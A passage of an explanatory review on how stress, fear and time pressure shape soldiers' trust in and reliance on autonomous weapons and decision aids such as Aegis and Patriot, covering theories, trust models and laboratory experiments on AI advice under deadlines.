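# How stress and time pressure change soldiers' trust in autonomous systems and their use of them in combat

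## What trust, reliance, stress and time pressure mean, and which systems soldiers rely on

Armed forces use machines that detect targets, recommend what to do about them and in some cases fire or drive by themselves. Soldiers have to decide how much to leave to these machines, often while frightened, tired or short of time. Most research on such decisions comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from calmer settings than combat, such as cockpits, factories and psychology laboratories.

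For example, an air defence crew might see a new track on its radar screen, which is the moving mark that the radar's software builds up for one object in the air. The software labels the track "hostile". If the label is right, a missile will arrive in under a minute, but if it is wrong, firing could kill the pilot of a friendly aircraft. The crew can fire, hold fire, or spend some of the remaining seconds checking whether the track's speed, course and radio replies fit the label.

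### Trust and reliance

The crew's trust in the software is separate from its reliance on the label. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, or leaving the task to it, whatever the person says they feel. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but does not have time to engage it. A crew that doubts the label may still fire on it because there is no time to form its own view, and anyone who saw only the launch would mistake this for trust.

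In another much-cited definition, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that studies starting from different definitions are hard to compare. Defining trust as an attitude is more useful for combat because it allows for a soldier who relies on a machine without trusting it.

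Trust also varies for reasons unrelated to the machine. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) adopts a division of the influences on trust into a person's general disposition towards machines, what they have learned from using this particular machine, and the current situation, which includes their mental load and emotional state. Stress and time pressure can change the situation very quickly, even when the software stays the same.

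Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. Suppose identification software is right 98 times in 100 over open sea but 70 times in 100 near a busy airport. A crew that accepts every label relies on the software equally in both places, but that reliance is close to calibrated only over the sea. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short. They also ask whether trust changes enough when the system's capability changes, and whether it attaches to the right part of the system. An operator can, for example, trust a radar's tracking but doubt its identifications.

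Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no alert, when the person could have known better. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish its two usual forms. In an error of commission, the person follows an incorrect direction. For example, a crew fires on a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile, although other readings on the screen contradict the label. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no warning came, as when the software misses a real missile and the crew does not respond, although a second sensor shows it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, as when the crew rejects a correct label in favour of its own hunch or a colleague's.

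The words "could have known better" are hard to apply under time pressure. Evidence that contradicts the machine may be on the screen, yet a crew with forty seconds may be unable to find it, read it and weigh it. There is no sharp line between automation bias and a mistake that any careful person would have made in the time available, but it is worth asking which occurred in every experiment and accident where people made an error by following a machine.

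### Time pressure, acute stress, workload, emotion and fatigue

Time pressure means having less time than a person needs, or feels they need, to do a task well. It depends on the person as well as the number of seconds, since forty seconds may be plenty for an experienced operator but far too few for a new one.

Acute stress is a short-term physical and mental response to a threat or demand that a person feels may exceed their resources. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, follows the psychologist Richard Lazarus's view that stress depends on how people appraise a demand and cope with it. People who believe they can meet a demand are aroused, but they experience it as a challenge. If they believe they can't meet it, they experience it as a threat.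 During acute stress, the heart beats faster and contracts more strongly, and blood pressure and stress hormone levels rise. The body returns to its normal balance when the episode ends.

Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and effort their current tasks take up. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. The time demand scale comes close to measuring time pressure, so a high workload score can partly reflect time pressure.

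Emotion and stress overlap but are not the same. Neubauer and colleagues describe fear as a combination of bodily changes, feelings and a readiness to act that makes a person alert to danger and ready to escape. But a soldier who is angry after a friend's death may not feel hurried or outmatched. Fatigue is tiredness that comes with reduced physical or mental capacity. It can come from lost sleep, the hour of the day or the task itself, and even a long watch over an empty radar screen can cause it.

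Time pressure, fear, heavy workload and fatigue tend to occur together in combat. An attack may leave a crew forty seconds to respond, frighten them and add tracks to their screen, all after a sleepless night. Experimenters usually change only one of these pressures, for example by adding a countdown clock, a second task or a night without sleep, so that they can tell what caused the effect. Each result therefore applies only to the pressure tested. Adding the separate effects together does not give the combined effect, because fear might make a tired soldier more alert or might use up his remaining attention.

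### Three kinds of system

A supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US policy definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes such weapons in the wider category of autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while a further update of the policy was pending, says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" and both with "lethal autonomous".

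The two standard examples are Aegis, which the US Navy carries on ships, and Patriot, which the US Army uses on land. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar, track them and guide interceptor missiles towards them. How much the crew leaves to the machine depends on the setting, and Kahn and colleagues lay the settings of the two systems side by side. (A "doctrine" on Aegis is a set of rules that the crew switches on.)

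| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Detects and displays the track | Judges identity from location, speed, emissions and the friend-or-foe reply |
| Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Assigns the identity | Can check the identity against the same signs |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Picks out threatening targets | Gives the order to fire |
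| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Fires on threats that meet set parameters | Watches, and can halt the engagement |

In the automatic engagement settings, the crew relies on the system by letting the engagement run and stops relying on it only by stepping in. In the semiautomatic settings, someone has to give the order to engage, and relying on the system means giving that order because the software picked out the target. If the crew gives the order every time without checking, the semiautomatic setting works like the automatic one.

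These weapons have automatic settings largely because crews have so little time. In its 2012 directive, which it replaced in 2023, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more missiles or aircraft than a crew could handle one by one. In 2002 guidance quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that crews facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide. The time available can also change how a crew should interpret evidence. The friend-or-foe system sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In a 1991 manual, the US Navy told trainees that this equipment might be faulty and that, if no reply came, they should get as many aircraft as possible to the contact. If time was short,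 they had to assume it was an enemy. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft they should not have.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a person to approve each engagement, although many people believe it does. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much judgement a person can exercise in forty seconds depends partly on psychology.

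A decision support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is software that gathers data and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action for a person to accept or reject. Relying on such a system means accepting its recommendation, in whole or in part. For example, an officer might agree that a building is a command post but reject the proposed strike. Time pressure can come from a commander who wants more targets by the evening as well as from an incoming missile.

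Relying on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft means delegating a task to it and turning to something else. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Army's interest in supply convoys in which soldiers drive the first truck and unmanned trucks follow. RAND researchers estimated that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The Air Force's Skyborg programme envisaged cheap autonomous drones that would carry sensors ahead of crewed fighters, so that the pilots could stay further from danger. This kind of delegation lasts for minutes or hours and can be partial. For example, a soldier in the convoy may leave the steering to the trucks but still look back at every bend to check on them.

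A human-machine team is a person and a machine that depend on each other to finish a shared task. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues thought most intelligent systems were still tools rather than teammates.

These differences matter in studies of stress because an operator's inaction has different results depending on the system. If fear makes an operator freeze while Patriot is in automatic engagement mode, the missile still launches, and an observer records reliance. If the operator were in the same state but using a decision support system that does nothing without approval, an observer would record a rejected recommendation.

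### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists sixteen kinds of self-report. The most used questionnaire with a known source has twelve items covering both trust and distrust. Scales that researchers make up for their own studies are even more common, and often consist of a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. A useful variant also asks how confident participants are in doing the task unaided, since people may decline good help because they think they can do better. All but the shortest questionnaires interrupt the task or have to wait until it is over, when participants already remember it as neater than it was.

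Behaviour is easier to record during the task. The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the machine's. It overstates how much the person relies on the machine, because the two would often have agreed anyway. Some experimenters therefore ask for the person's own judgement first, then show the machine's, and measure how often the person switches when the two differ. Suppose an operator judges 100 tracks alone and matches the software on 80. Of the other 20, the operator switches to the software's answer on 5. The agreement rate is 85 percent, but the switching rate is 25 percent. With uncrewed vehicles, the equivalent measures are how often people hand over a task and how often they take it back.

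Researchers also measure trust by timing people, taking long checking as a sign of doubt and a quick decision to accept as a sign of trust. This is risky in studies of time pressure, because a deadline makes everyone check less and decide faster, whatever they think of the machine. A researcher who treats short checking as trust will almost inevitably find that time pressure increases trust, even if trust hasn't changed. Workload causes a similar problem, and Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may rely on a system because they have no attention to spare.

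Bodily measures of trust include eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweat) and brain activity. Heart rate and skin conductance are used because a trusted partner should make a person calmer, but soldiers under fire have many other reasons not to be calm. Stites and colleagues note that heart rate may reflect stress or workload more than trust. Fatigue also tends to lower heart rate while acute stress raises it, so a reading from an exhausted and frightened soldier is very hard to interpret. Skin conductance shows arousal but not whether it is pleasant. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as the main measure of trust. They think better of eye tracking, which shows how often a person looks at what the machine is doing. But looking is a form of checking, and people also have less time for it under a deadline.

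Measures of trust and reliance often disagree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses one version of this problem, known as the "trust reliance paradox", and stated trust and actual use also diverged in an experiment with military aviators. Sometimes the cause is a bad questionnaire or a poorly chosen proxy, but often both measures are accurate. For example, an operator may fire on every labelled target in a drill because he has no time to do anything else, then truthfully say afterward that he never believed the labels. For this reason, Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports alongside behaviour and controlling for workload and risk.

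## Theories of how pressure changes reliance on a machine

Psychologists have proposed several theories of how pressure affects judgement. Most come from research on people who had no machine advising them, so to apply one to an air defence crew, researchers must decide which part of the crew's task it describes. The predicted effect on reliance often depends on that choice.

### Narrower attention and fewer checks

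*The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) argued that strong emotion narrows the range of cues a person uses. A cue is any piece of information that could guide a decision. People keep using central cues, which bear directly on the task, but stop using peripheral ones, which are only sometimes or partly relevant. On a radar screen, the word "hostile" beside a track might be a central cue and an aircraft's slow climb after takeoff a peripheral one, so a frightened operator would read the label but miss the climb.

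The narrowing itself has reasonable support. An eye-tracking experiment, *Performance Under Stress*, found that stressed people paid less attention to the features of a card-gambling task and were less aware of them. The step from narrowing to reliance is weaker, because the theory doesn't specify which cues an operator will treat as central. For someone who has spent years watching altitude, the altitude reading may be central and the software's label peripheral. Researchers can also easily decide afterwards that whatever the operator looked at must have been the central cue.

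Robert Hockey's compensatory control theory, from 1997, is about effort rather than attention. According to 1cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, an online summary, people do well-learned tasks more or less automatically while demands are low. When demands become too high for this, they deliberately put in more effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so performance may eventually fall if the stress is intense and lasts long enough. Before that happens, the strain shows in other ways, for example when people drop side tasks. Szalma and Teo (2012) describe a similar sequence, in which people start to feel stressed and overloaded before the stress is high enough to damage their performance.

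A crew's main task is to deal with each track in time, and checking the software's label can become a side task. A crew that had stopped checking could still score perfectly in an exercise until the software made a mistake.

Experiments on monitoring support this part of the theory fairly directly. Lee and See describe studies in which people who watched highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at noticing its failures. People with no other tasks caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults. The participants were busy but not in danger, so the studies are better evidence about workload than about fear. Lee and See also point out that poor monitoring need not come from excessive trust, since operators may be balancing the time and attention a check takes against the chance of finding a fault. If software fails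 once in a thousand tracks and each check takes ten seconds during a missile attack, skipping most checks may be sensible.

### Intuition and habit

Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, proposed that stress switches people from deliberation to intuition. In this model, stress reduces activity in the prefrontal brain regions that support deliberate control and increases it in deeper regions that produce emotional reactions. People then act on their first response without examining it. Yu drew on earlier findings that stressed people act more from habit, adjust their first judgements less and rely more on gut feelings in social situations. He offered the model for later research to test.

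Tests so far have given conflicting results. In *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, volunteers answered questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Those who had taken cortisol, a stress hormone, gave more of the tempting answers. A drug that stimulates the noradrenaline system, which also becomes more active under stress, had no such effect. This difference could matter in combat because the body releases noradrenaline within seconds, whereas cortisol builds up over minutes. If cortisol is responsible for the shift, a crew facing the first missile of an attack may have to decide before the shift begins, while a crew more than an hour into an attack would feel its full effect.

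Other results count against Yu's model. In *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect* (Robinson, Bond and Roiser, 2015), participants were told to expect electric shocks at unpredictable moments. They felt stressed, but this did not change how far the wording of a choice swayed them, or how strongly they preferred a small reward now to a larger one later. *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence* (Shields, Lam and colleagues, 2016) found that stress improved decisions. *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, claims support for the model partly because people chose safe options more often just after stress. That is weak evidence, since people can also choose the safe option after careful thought. The switch to intuition is therefore a plausible hypothesis about some decisions, but it should not be treated as a general law.

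Even if the switch happens, its effect on reliance depends on the habit that takes over. Under stress, a crew that has practised firing on every "hostile" label would rely more on the software, while a crew that has practised asking another unit for its radar picture would rely on it less. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* describes a related paradox among firefighters, whose guidance allows them to depart from standard procedure when lives are at risk, even though the stress of such moments may make them more likely to follow it. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* suggests that personal defaults matter in a similar way, because the effect of stress depended on how honest a person already tended to be.

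The order in which information arrives may also affect how much an operator relies on the software. If stressed people stick to their first judgement, an operator who sees the software's label before forming a view will probably accept it, while one who has already decided that the track is an airliner will probably keep that view when the software disagrees.

### Feelings and self-confidence

Lee and See describe three ways people come to trust a machine. In the analytic route, people reason from evidence, such as how often the software has been right. In the analogical route, they rely on categories, rules and reputation, as when an operator trusts a system because the Navy has certified it. In the affective route, they rely on feeling. Lee and See consider this route dominant because feelings influence reasoning about a machine more than reasoning influences feelings. They also say that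 emotion can guide behaviour when no rule fits the situation and people lack the attention to reason it through.

Pressure should therefore give feelings more weight, because analysis takes time. An operator's feeling about the software might come from a hundred successful drills or from one frightening failure the night before, so pressure could raise or lower reliance. Certification may not help much. Lee and See warn that trust based on categories and rules is fragile when conditions become abnormal, as they are in most battles.

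Most of their evidence for the influence of feeling comes from research outside automation. In one set of gambling experiments, healthy people began to sweat slightly before risky choices and avoided those choices before they could explain why. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but chose much worse. These experiments show that feelings help people choose under uncertainty, but not that a frightened soldier gives more weight to a feeling about a machine.

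Self-confidence can also change reliance, and it can do so without any change in trust. A model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, makes this explicit:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Here n counts successive decisions, T is trust in the automation, SC is the operator's self-confidence in doing the task by hand, and P is the preference for using the automation. When P is positive, the operator leans towards the machine. Trust and self-confidence each change gradually. For trust, the rule is

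T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

where B is what the operator currently believes the machine can do and s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows that belief. Self-confidence follows the same rule, with B replaced by the operator's belief about their own ability.

Suppose an operator's trust in the machine stays at 0.65 while self-confidence starts at 0.80. P is −0.15, so the operator works by hand. When the screen fills with tracks, the operator's belief in their own ability drops to 0.40. With s at 0.5 and no noise, self-confidence falls to 0.60 and P rises to 0.05, so the operator hands the task to the machine even though trust in it hasn't changed.

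Lee and See report experimental evidence that operators with low self-confidence were more inclined to use an automatic controller. In a study of a navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city and were confident of finding their own way. Gao and Lee's equations have no separate term for stress or deadlines, so in their model these can affect reliance only by changing what operators believe about the machine or themselves. The model does not predict whether danger lowers soldiers' confidence or raises it, as might happen with angry soldiers.

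### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on how people judge risk, whereas a simpler theory of emotion would predict similar effects because both are unpleasant. In their theory, each emotion comes with a way of seeing events that affects later judgements. Fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. They found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices.

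The effect of fear has broader support than the contrast with anger. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants. On average, more fear went with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between people, and results varied widely from study to study. The comparisons with anger do not quite fit the theory. If anger pushes people the opposite way from fear, the gap between frightened and angry people should be larger than the gap between frightened and calm people. In these studies it was smaller, with an average effect of 0.13 against 0.25, although only 15 results compared fear with anger.

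Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four experiments with 780 Americans online. The predicted pattern appeared in people's optimism about the future in general and about positive and ambiguous events, but not in their optimism about negative events or their willingness to take risks. The two missing effects matter for combat, where a crew must judge whether something terrible is about to happen and then choose what to do. The researchers measured how fearful or angry people usually are and left out the original experiment that made people frightened or angry on the spot, so their study can't establish how sudden fear affects a normally calm soldier.

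These studies also differ from combat in the source of the emotion. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, point out that researchers often study emotions unrelated to the decision, such as fear left over from a film, when they want to know about emotions that the decision causes. In combat, an operator's fear comes from the same missile that the software may have misidentified.

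It is also unclear what counts as caution at a missile console. A crew may feel safer firing if it is afraid of being hit, or holding fire if it is afraid of killing a friendly pilot. Accepting the software's advice could be cautious or reckless, depending on what it recommends.

### The inverted U

The best-known idea about stress and performance is the Yerkes–Dodson law, which dates from 1908. It is usually drawn as an upside-down U, with performance poor when people are drowsy, better as they become more alert, and worse again when they become too agitated.

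Unless a researcher knows beforehand where the peak lies for a given person and task, the curve can fit almost any result. The researcher can explain better performance under stress by placing soldiers to the left of the peak, worse performance by placing them to the right, and no change by saying they moved from one side to the other. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) called the theory "untestable" for this reason. It described the theory as useful for explaining confusing results afterwards but of little use to an equipment designer or platoon leader who needs to predict how people will react.

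Later findings are also too varied to fit a single curve. *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* cites studies in which stressed men chose riskier lotteries and stressed women chose safer ones. Timing may also matter. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* cites earlier work in which people avoided risk 5 or 18 minutes after a stressful event but preferred it after 28 minutes. Its own participants were cautious about gains two hours after the stress. The inverted U describes how well people perform, so it doesn't predict whether an operator who performs badly will accept wrong labels or reject right ones.

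### Why the theories predict opposite results

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, warn that time pressure could lead people either to accept a machine's support uncritically or to reject it uncritically. Both can follow from the same mechanism:

| Mechanism | Reliance rises if | Reliance falls if |
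|---|---|---|
| Narrower attention | The machine's advice is the central cue | The person's attention is fixed on another cue |
| Protecting the main task | Checking the advice takes effort | Using the machine takes effort |
| Habit | The drill is to follow the advice | The drill is to work by hand or ask someone |
| Sticking to a first judgement | The advice arrives first | The person decides first |
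| Feeling | The machine feels dependable | A recent failure still rankles |
| Self-confidence | Pressure makes people doubt themselves | Pressure makes them surer of themselves |

The argument that pressure increases reliance is strongest when the advice is already on the screen and checking it takes time. Neerincx and colleagues describe models in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and a deadline lowers the amount they require. A label that supplies most of that evidence would then determine the decision. But if the machine takes several steps to set up, the same deadline could lead the operator to work by hand instead.

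A hurried person has to divide their attention between colleagues and the machine. Neerincx and colleagues report that groups under time pressure focus on finishing and agreeing, and put less effort into comparing alternatives. A crew might therefore settle on the first answer it hears, whether that is the software's label or a colleague's call. Lee and See cite research in which people were more likely to neglect help from a machine than help from a person, even though they said they preferred the machine.

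People under pressure may also rely more on their expectation of a threat. According to the National Academies, the psychologist Christopher Wickens conjectured that stress contributed when the crew of the US warship Vincennes, believing they were under attack, shot down an Iranian airliner. But Trapp and Vilares (2020), in *Bayesian decision-making under stress-preserved weighting of prior and likelihood information*, found that stress did not change how people weighed expectations against new evidence in simple perceptual decisions. A deadline could still make expectations more influential, because a crew with ten seconds to decide has less time to collect evidence that might contradict them.

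All these predictions are harder to apply to experts. Neerincx and colleagues note that experienced people often develop quick rules of thumb that work well in uncertain conditions. An expert who ignores the software after a two-second glance may be using a good rule that a novice doesn't have.

### When deferring to the machine makes sense

Relying more on a machine under time pressure is not necessarily a bias. In an invented example, an operator and a piece of software each classify tracks as hostile or friendly. Working alone, the operator is right 92 percent of the time with 60 seconds per track and 70 percent with 10 seconds. The software is right 85 percent of the time however long the operator has.

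Always deferring to the software makes an operator 7 percentage points less accurate than working alone when there are 60 seconds to decide, but 15 points more accurate when there are 10. An operator who works alone with 60 seconds and defers with 10 has therefore chosen well both times. If the operator's own accuracy rises steadily between 10 and 60 seconds, it matches the software's at about 44 seconds, and deferring is more accurate whenever there is less time.

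If combat conditions, such as jamming or unfamiliar aircraft, cut the software's accuracy to 60 percent while an operator with 10 seconds to decide is still right 70 percent of the time, deferring to the software lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. The last column of the table assumes that the operator's and the software's errors are independent.

| Conditions | Operator alone | Software alone | Effect of always deferring | How often the software is right when the two disagree |
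|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, normal | 92% | 85% | −7 points | 33% |
| 10 seconds, normal | 70% | 85% | +15 points | 71% |
| 10 seconds, combat | 70% | 60% | −10 points | 39% |

The last column shows why a high switching rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. In normal conditions with 10 seconds, an operator who switches to the software's answer at every disagreement will be right in 71 percent of those cases and wrong in the rest. An experimenter who counts only the errors would mistake this sensible policy for bias. Lee and See argue more generally that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it leads to some wrong outcomes.

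Whether to defer to the software is harder to judge in combat because the operator may not know that the software has become less accurate. At 10 seconds, always deferring is still better than always working alone if combat conditions affect fewer than 60 percent of the tracks, but worse if they affect more. The operator may also become less accurate. If fear cut the operator's accuracy to 55 percent, deferring to software that was right 60 percent of the time would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points.

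Trust may also take time to adjust when a machine's accuracy changes. Suppose an operator's trust matches the software's normal accuracy of 0.85, and the accuracy drops to 0.60. If trust follows Gao and Lee's rule with s at 0.2 and no noise, and the operator knows the new accuracy, it takes five decisions for trust to fall below 0.70, the level at which the operator would do better alone. In combat, crews may not find out quickly whether a label was right, so the delay could be much longer. *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions* describes a plan to test this kind of learning, using automation that is less reliable than participants expect and feedback that lets them correct themselves.

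Lee and See mention a proposal to give automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. The 10-second case in normal conditions supports this proposal, but the one in combat counts against it.

### The threshold for firing

The example so far treats all errors as equally bad. A crew deciding whether to fire also has to weigh the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft against the harm of letting a missile through.

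Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. Let C_false be the cost of firing on a friend, and C_miss the cost of holding fire against a real missile. Firing is a mistake only if the track is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire is a mistake only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The two are equal when p reaches the threshold

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

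and above that threshold, firing has the lower expected cost. For simplicity, this assumes that interceptors always hit and that the crew has to choose now, without waiting for more evidence.

If the two errors are equally bad, p* is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, so the crew should fire when the track is more likely hostile than friendly. If letting a missile through is four times as bad as hitting a friend, p* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The crew should then fire even though four out of five tracks at that threshold would be friendly.

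Fear can change this threshold without changing trust in the machine. Suppose a crew knows from experience that 40 percent of the tracks its software labels "hostile" are hostile, as are 25 percent of those it labels "friendly". When calm, the crew considers firing on a friendly track and failing to fire on a hostile one equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. It holds fire on both kinds of track, rejecting the "hostile" labels and accepting the "friendly" ones. After a missile kills people nearby, the crew considers failing to fire on a hostile track four times as bad as the other error, and its threshold drops to 0.2. It now fires on both kinds of track, accepting the "hostile" labels and rejecting the "friendly" ones. An observer might attribute the first change to automation bias and the second to algorithm aversion, although the crew's opinion of the software hasn't changed.

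Fear can also raise p itself, by making a crew think an attack is more likely. In the studies that Wake and colleagues combined, fear was associated with higher estimates of how likely bad events were and how bad they would be, with average correlations of 0.17 and 0.18. Either change could lead to the same launch. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the crew, before it decided whether to fire, how likely it thought the track was to be hostile.

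The threshold can also rise. A crew that shot down a friendly aircraft last week may dread doing it again. If it counts that error as four times as bad as failing to fire at an enemy, it needs to be 80 percent sure the aircraft is hostile before firing. Anger might have the opposite effect, by making a crew care less about whom it hits. Angry and frightened crews could then both fire more readily, even if their estimates of danger differed as Lerner and Keltner predict.

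A low threshold can be rational. If a ship has 300 people aboard and the unknown aircraft carries one pilot, failing to fire on an enemy may be many times worse than shooting down a harmless aircraft. Commanders can build this judgement into procedure, as the US Navy did when it told trainees to assume that a silent contact was an enemy if time was short. Fear distorts the decision when it moves the threshold away from the level that the crew and its commanders would defend when calm.

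## Laboratory experiments on time pressure

For nearly two decades, researchers have tested these predictions by giving people a task, a machine that is sometimes wrong and a countdown clock. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) cites a 2008 paper by Rice, Hughes and colleagues about dependence on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey about how time pressure changes the effects of automated decision aids. In the more recent experiments, the machine is an AI adviser and most participants work online.

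Experiments on deadlines need to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, because a single measure of agreement can hide a change in either. Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are right, and people with plenty of time follow 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. If a deadline raises these figures to 90 and 50 percent, people rely on the adviser more. If it changes them to 70 and 50 percent, people still follow 60 percent of all recommendations, but they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

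### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to prescribe medicines to a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, which participants used to choose one of five medicines. One was best, another worked but treated fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong. The AI adviser recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of cases, the second-best in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent. It scored 0.70 on average, with one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

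Some participants saw the recommendation together with the case. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure had one clock for the whole session and another showing a suggested limit of 60 seconds per patient, with 20 seconds to reconsider if the recommendation came after their first answer. The second clock turned red at zero and kept counting, but participants could still answer.

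In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks or without them.

| | Without clocks | With clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong or second-best advice, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Agreed with wrong or second-best advice, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy score, no adviser | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy score, advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy score, own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
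| Seconds per patient, advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per patient, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised agreement with poor advice by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). When participants answered before seeing the advice, the rise was 8 points. The 10-point difference between these rises is only weak evidence that answering first protects people from the effect of hurry, because its standard error, calculated from the published ones, is about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. A third group, which received advice in an unpredictable mix of the two orders and sometimes got none, agreed with poor advice slightly less under time pressure.

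The measure also counts second-best advice as poor. A hurried participant who checked that the recommended medicine worked but didn't look for a better one would appear in the first row of the table, although this isn't automation bias. Swaroop and colleagues did not report agreement with the best advice separately, so it is unclear from their figures whether hurried people also followed good advice more often.

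The extra reliance did little harm overall. Seeing the adviser's recommendation from the start raised accuracy by 11 points without the clocks and by 23 points with them, because hurried participants did so badly alone. With the advice, hurried participants scored 0.74, which was better than the adviser's own score. This fits the earlier argument that deferring can be sensible when time is short. Seeing the advice first also saved time. Participants took 41 seconds per patient, compared with 55 when they answered before seeing the advice, so they could treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes instead of about 22. A crew facing many tracks at once might reasonably care more about that difference than about the two points of accuracy that participants gained by answering first.

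An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found a much smaller effect. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the advice came first, participants agreed with poor advice 51 percent of the time without the clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to be because people who had worked with the clocks kept up their pace after the clocks disappeared. Experiments that put the same people through both conditions may therefore underestimate the effect of a deadline.

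The effect of time pressure can also depend on when in a decision it occurs. Cao, Gomez and Huang studied this in 2023, but only with people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time to study the case before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less, although the results also depended on the task.

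This fits the earlier suggestion that people under pressure stick to their first judgement because changing an answer takes effort.

### Telling good advice from bad

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared a time limit with the threat of losing money. About 300 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. People get only about 55 percent of these judgments right without help. The AI did much better on the full set of reviews, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that its advice was right exactly half the time. Participants knew from practice that the AI could be wrong, but after that they were never told whether an answer was correct.

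Every participant worked under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the money condition, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

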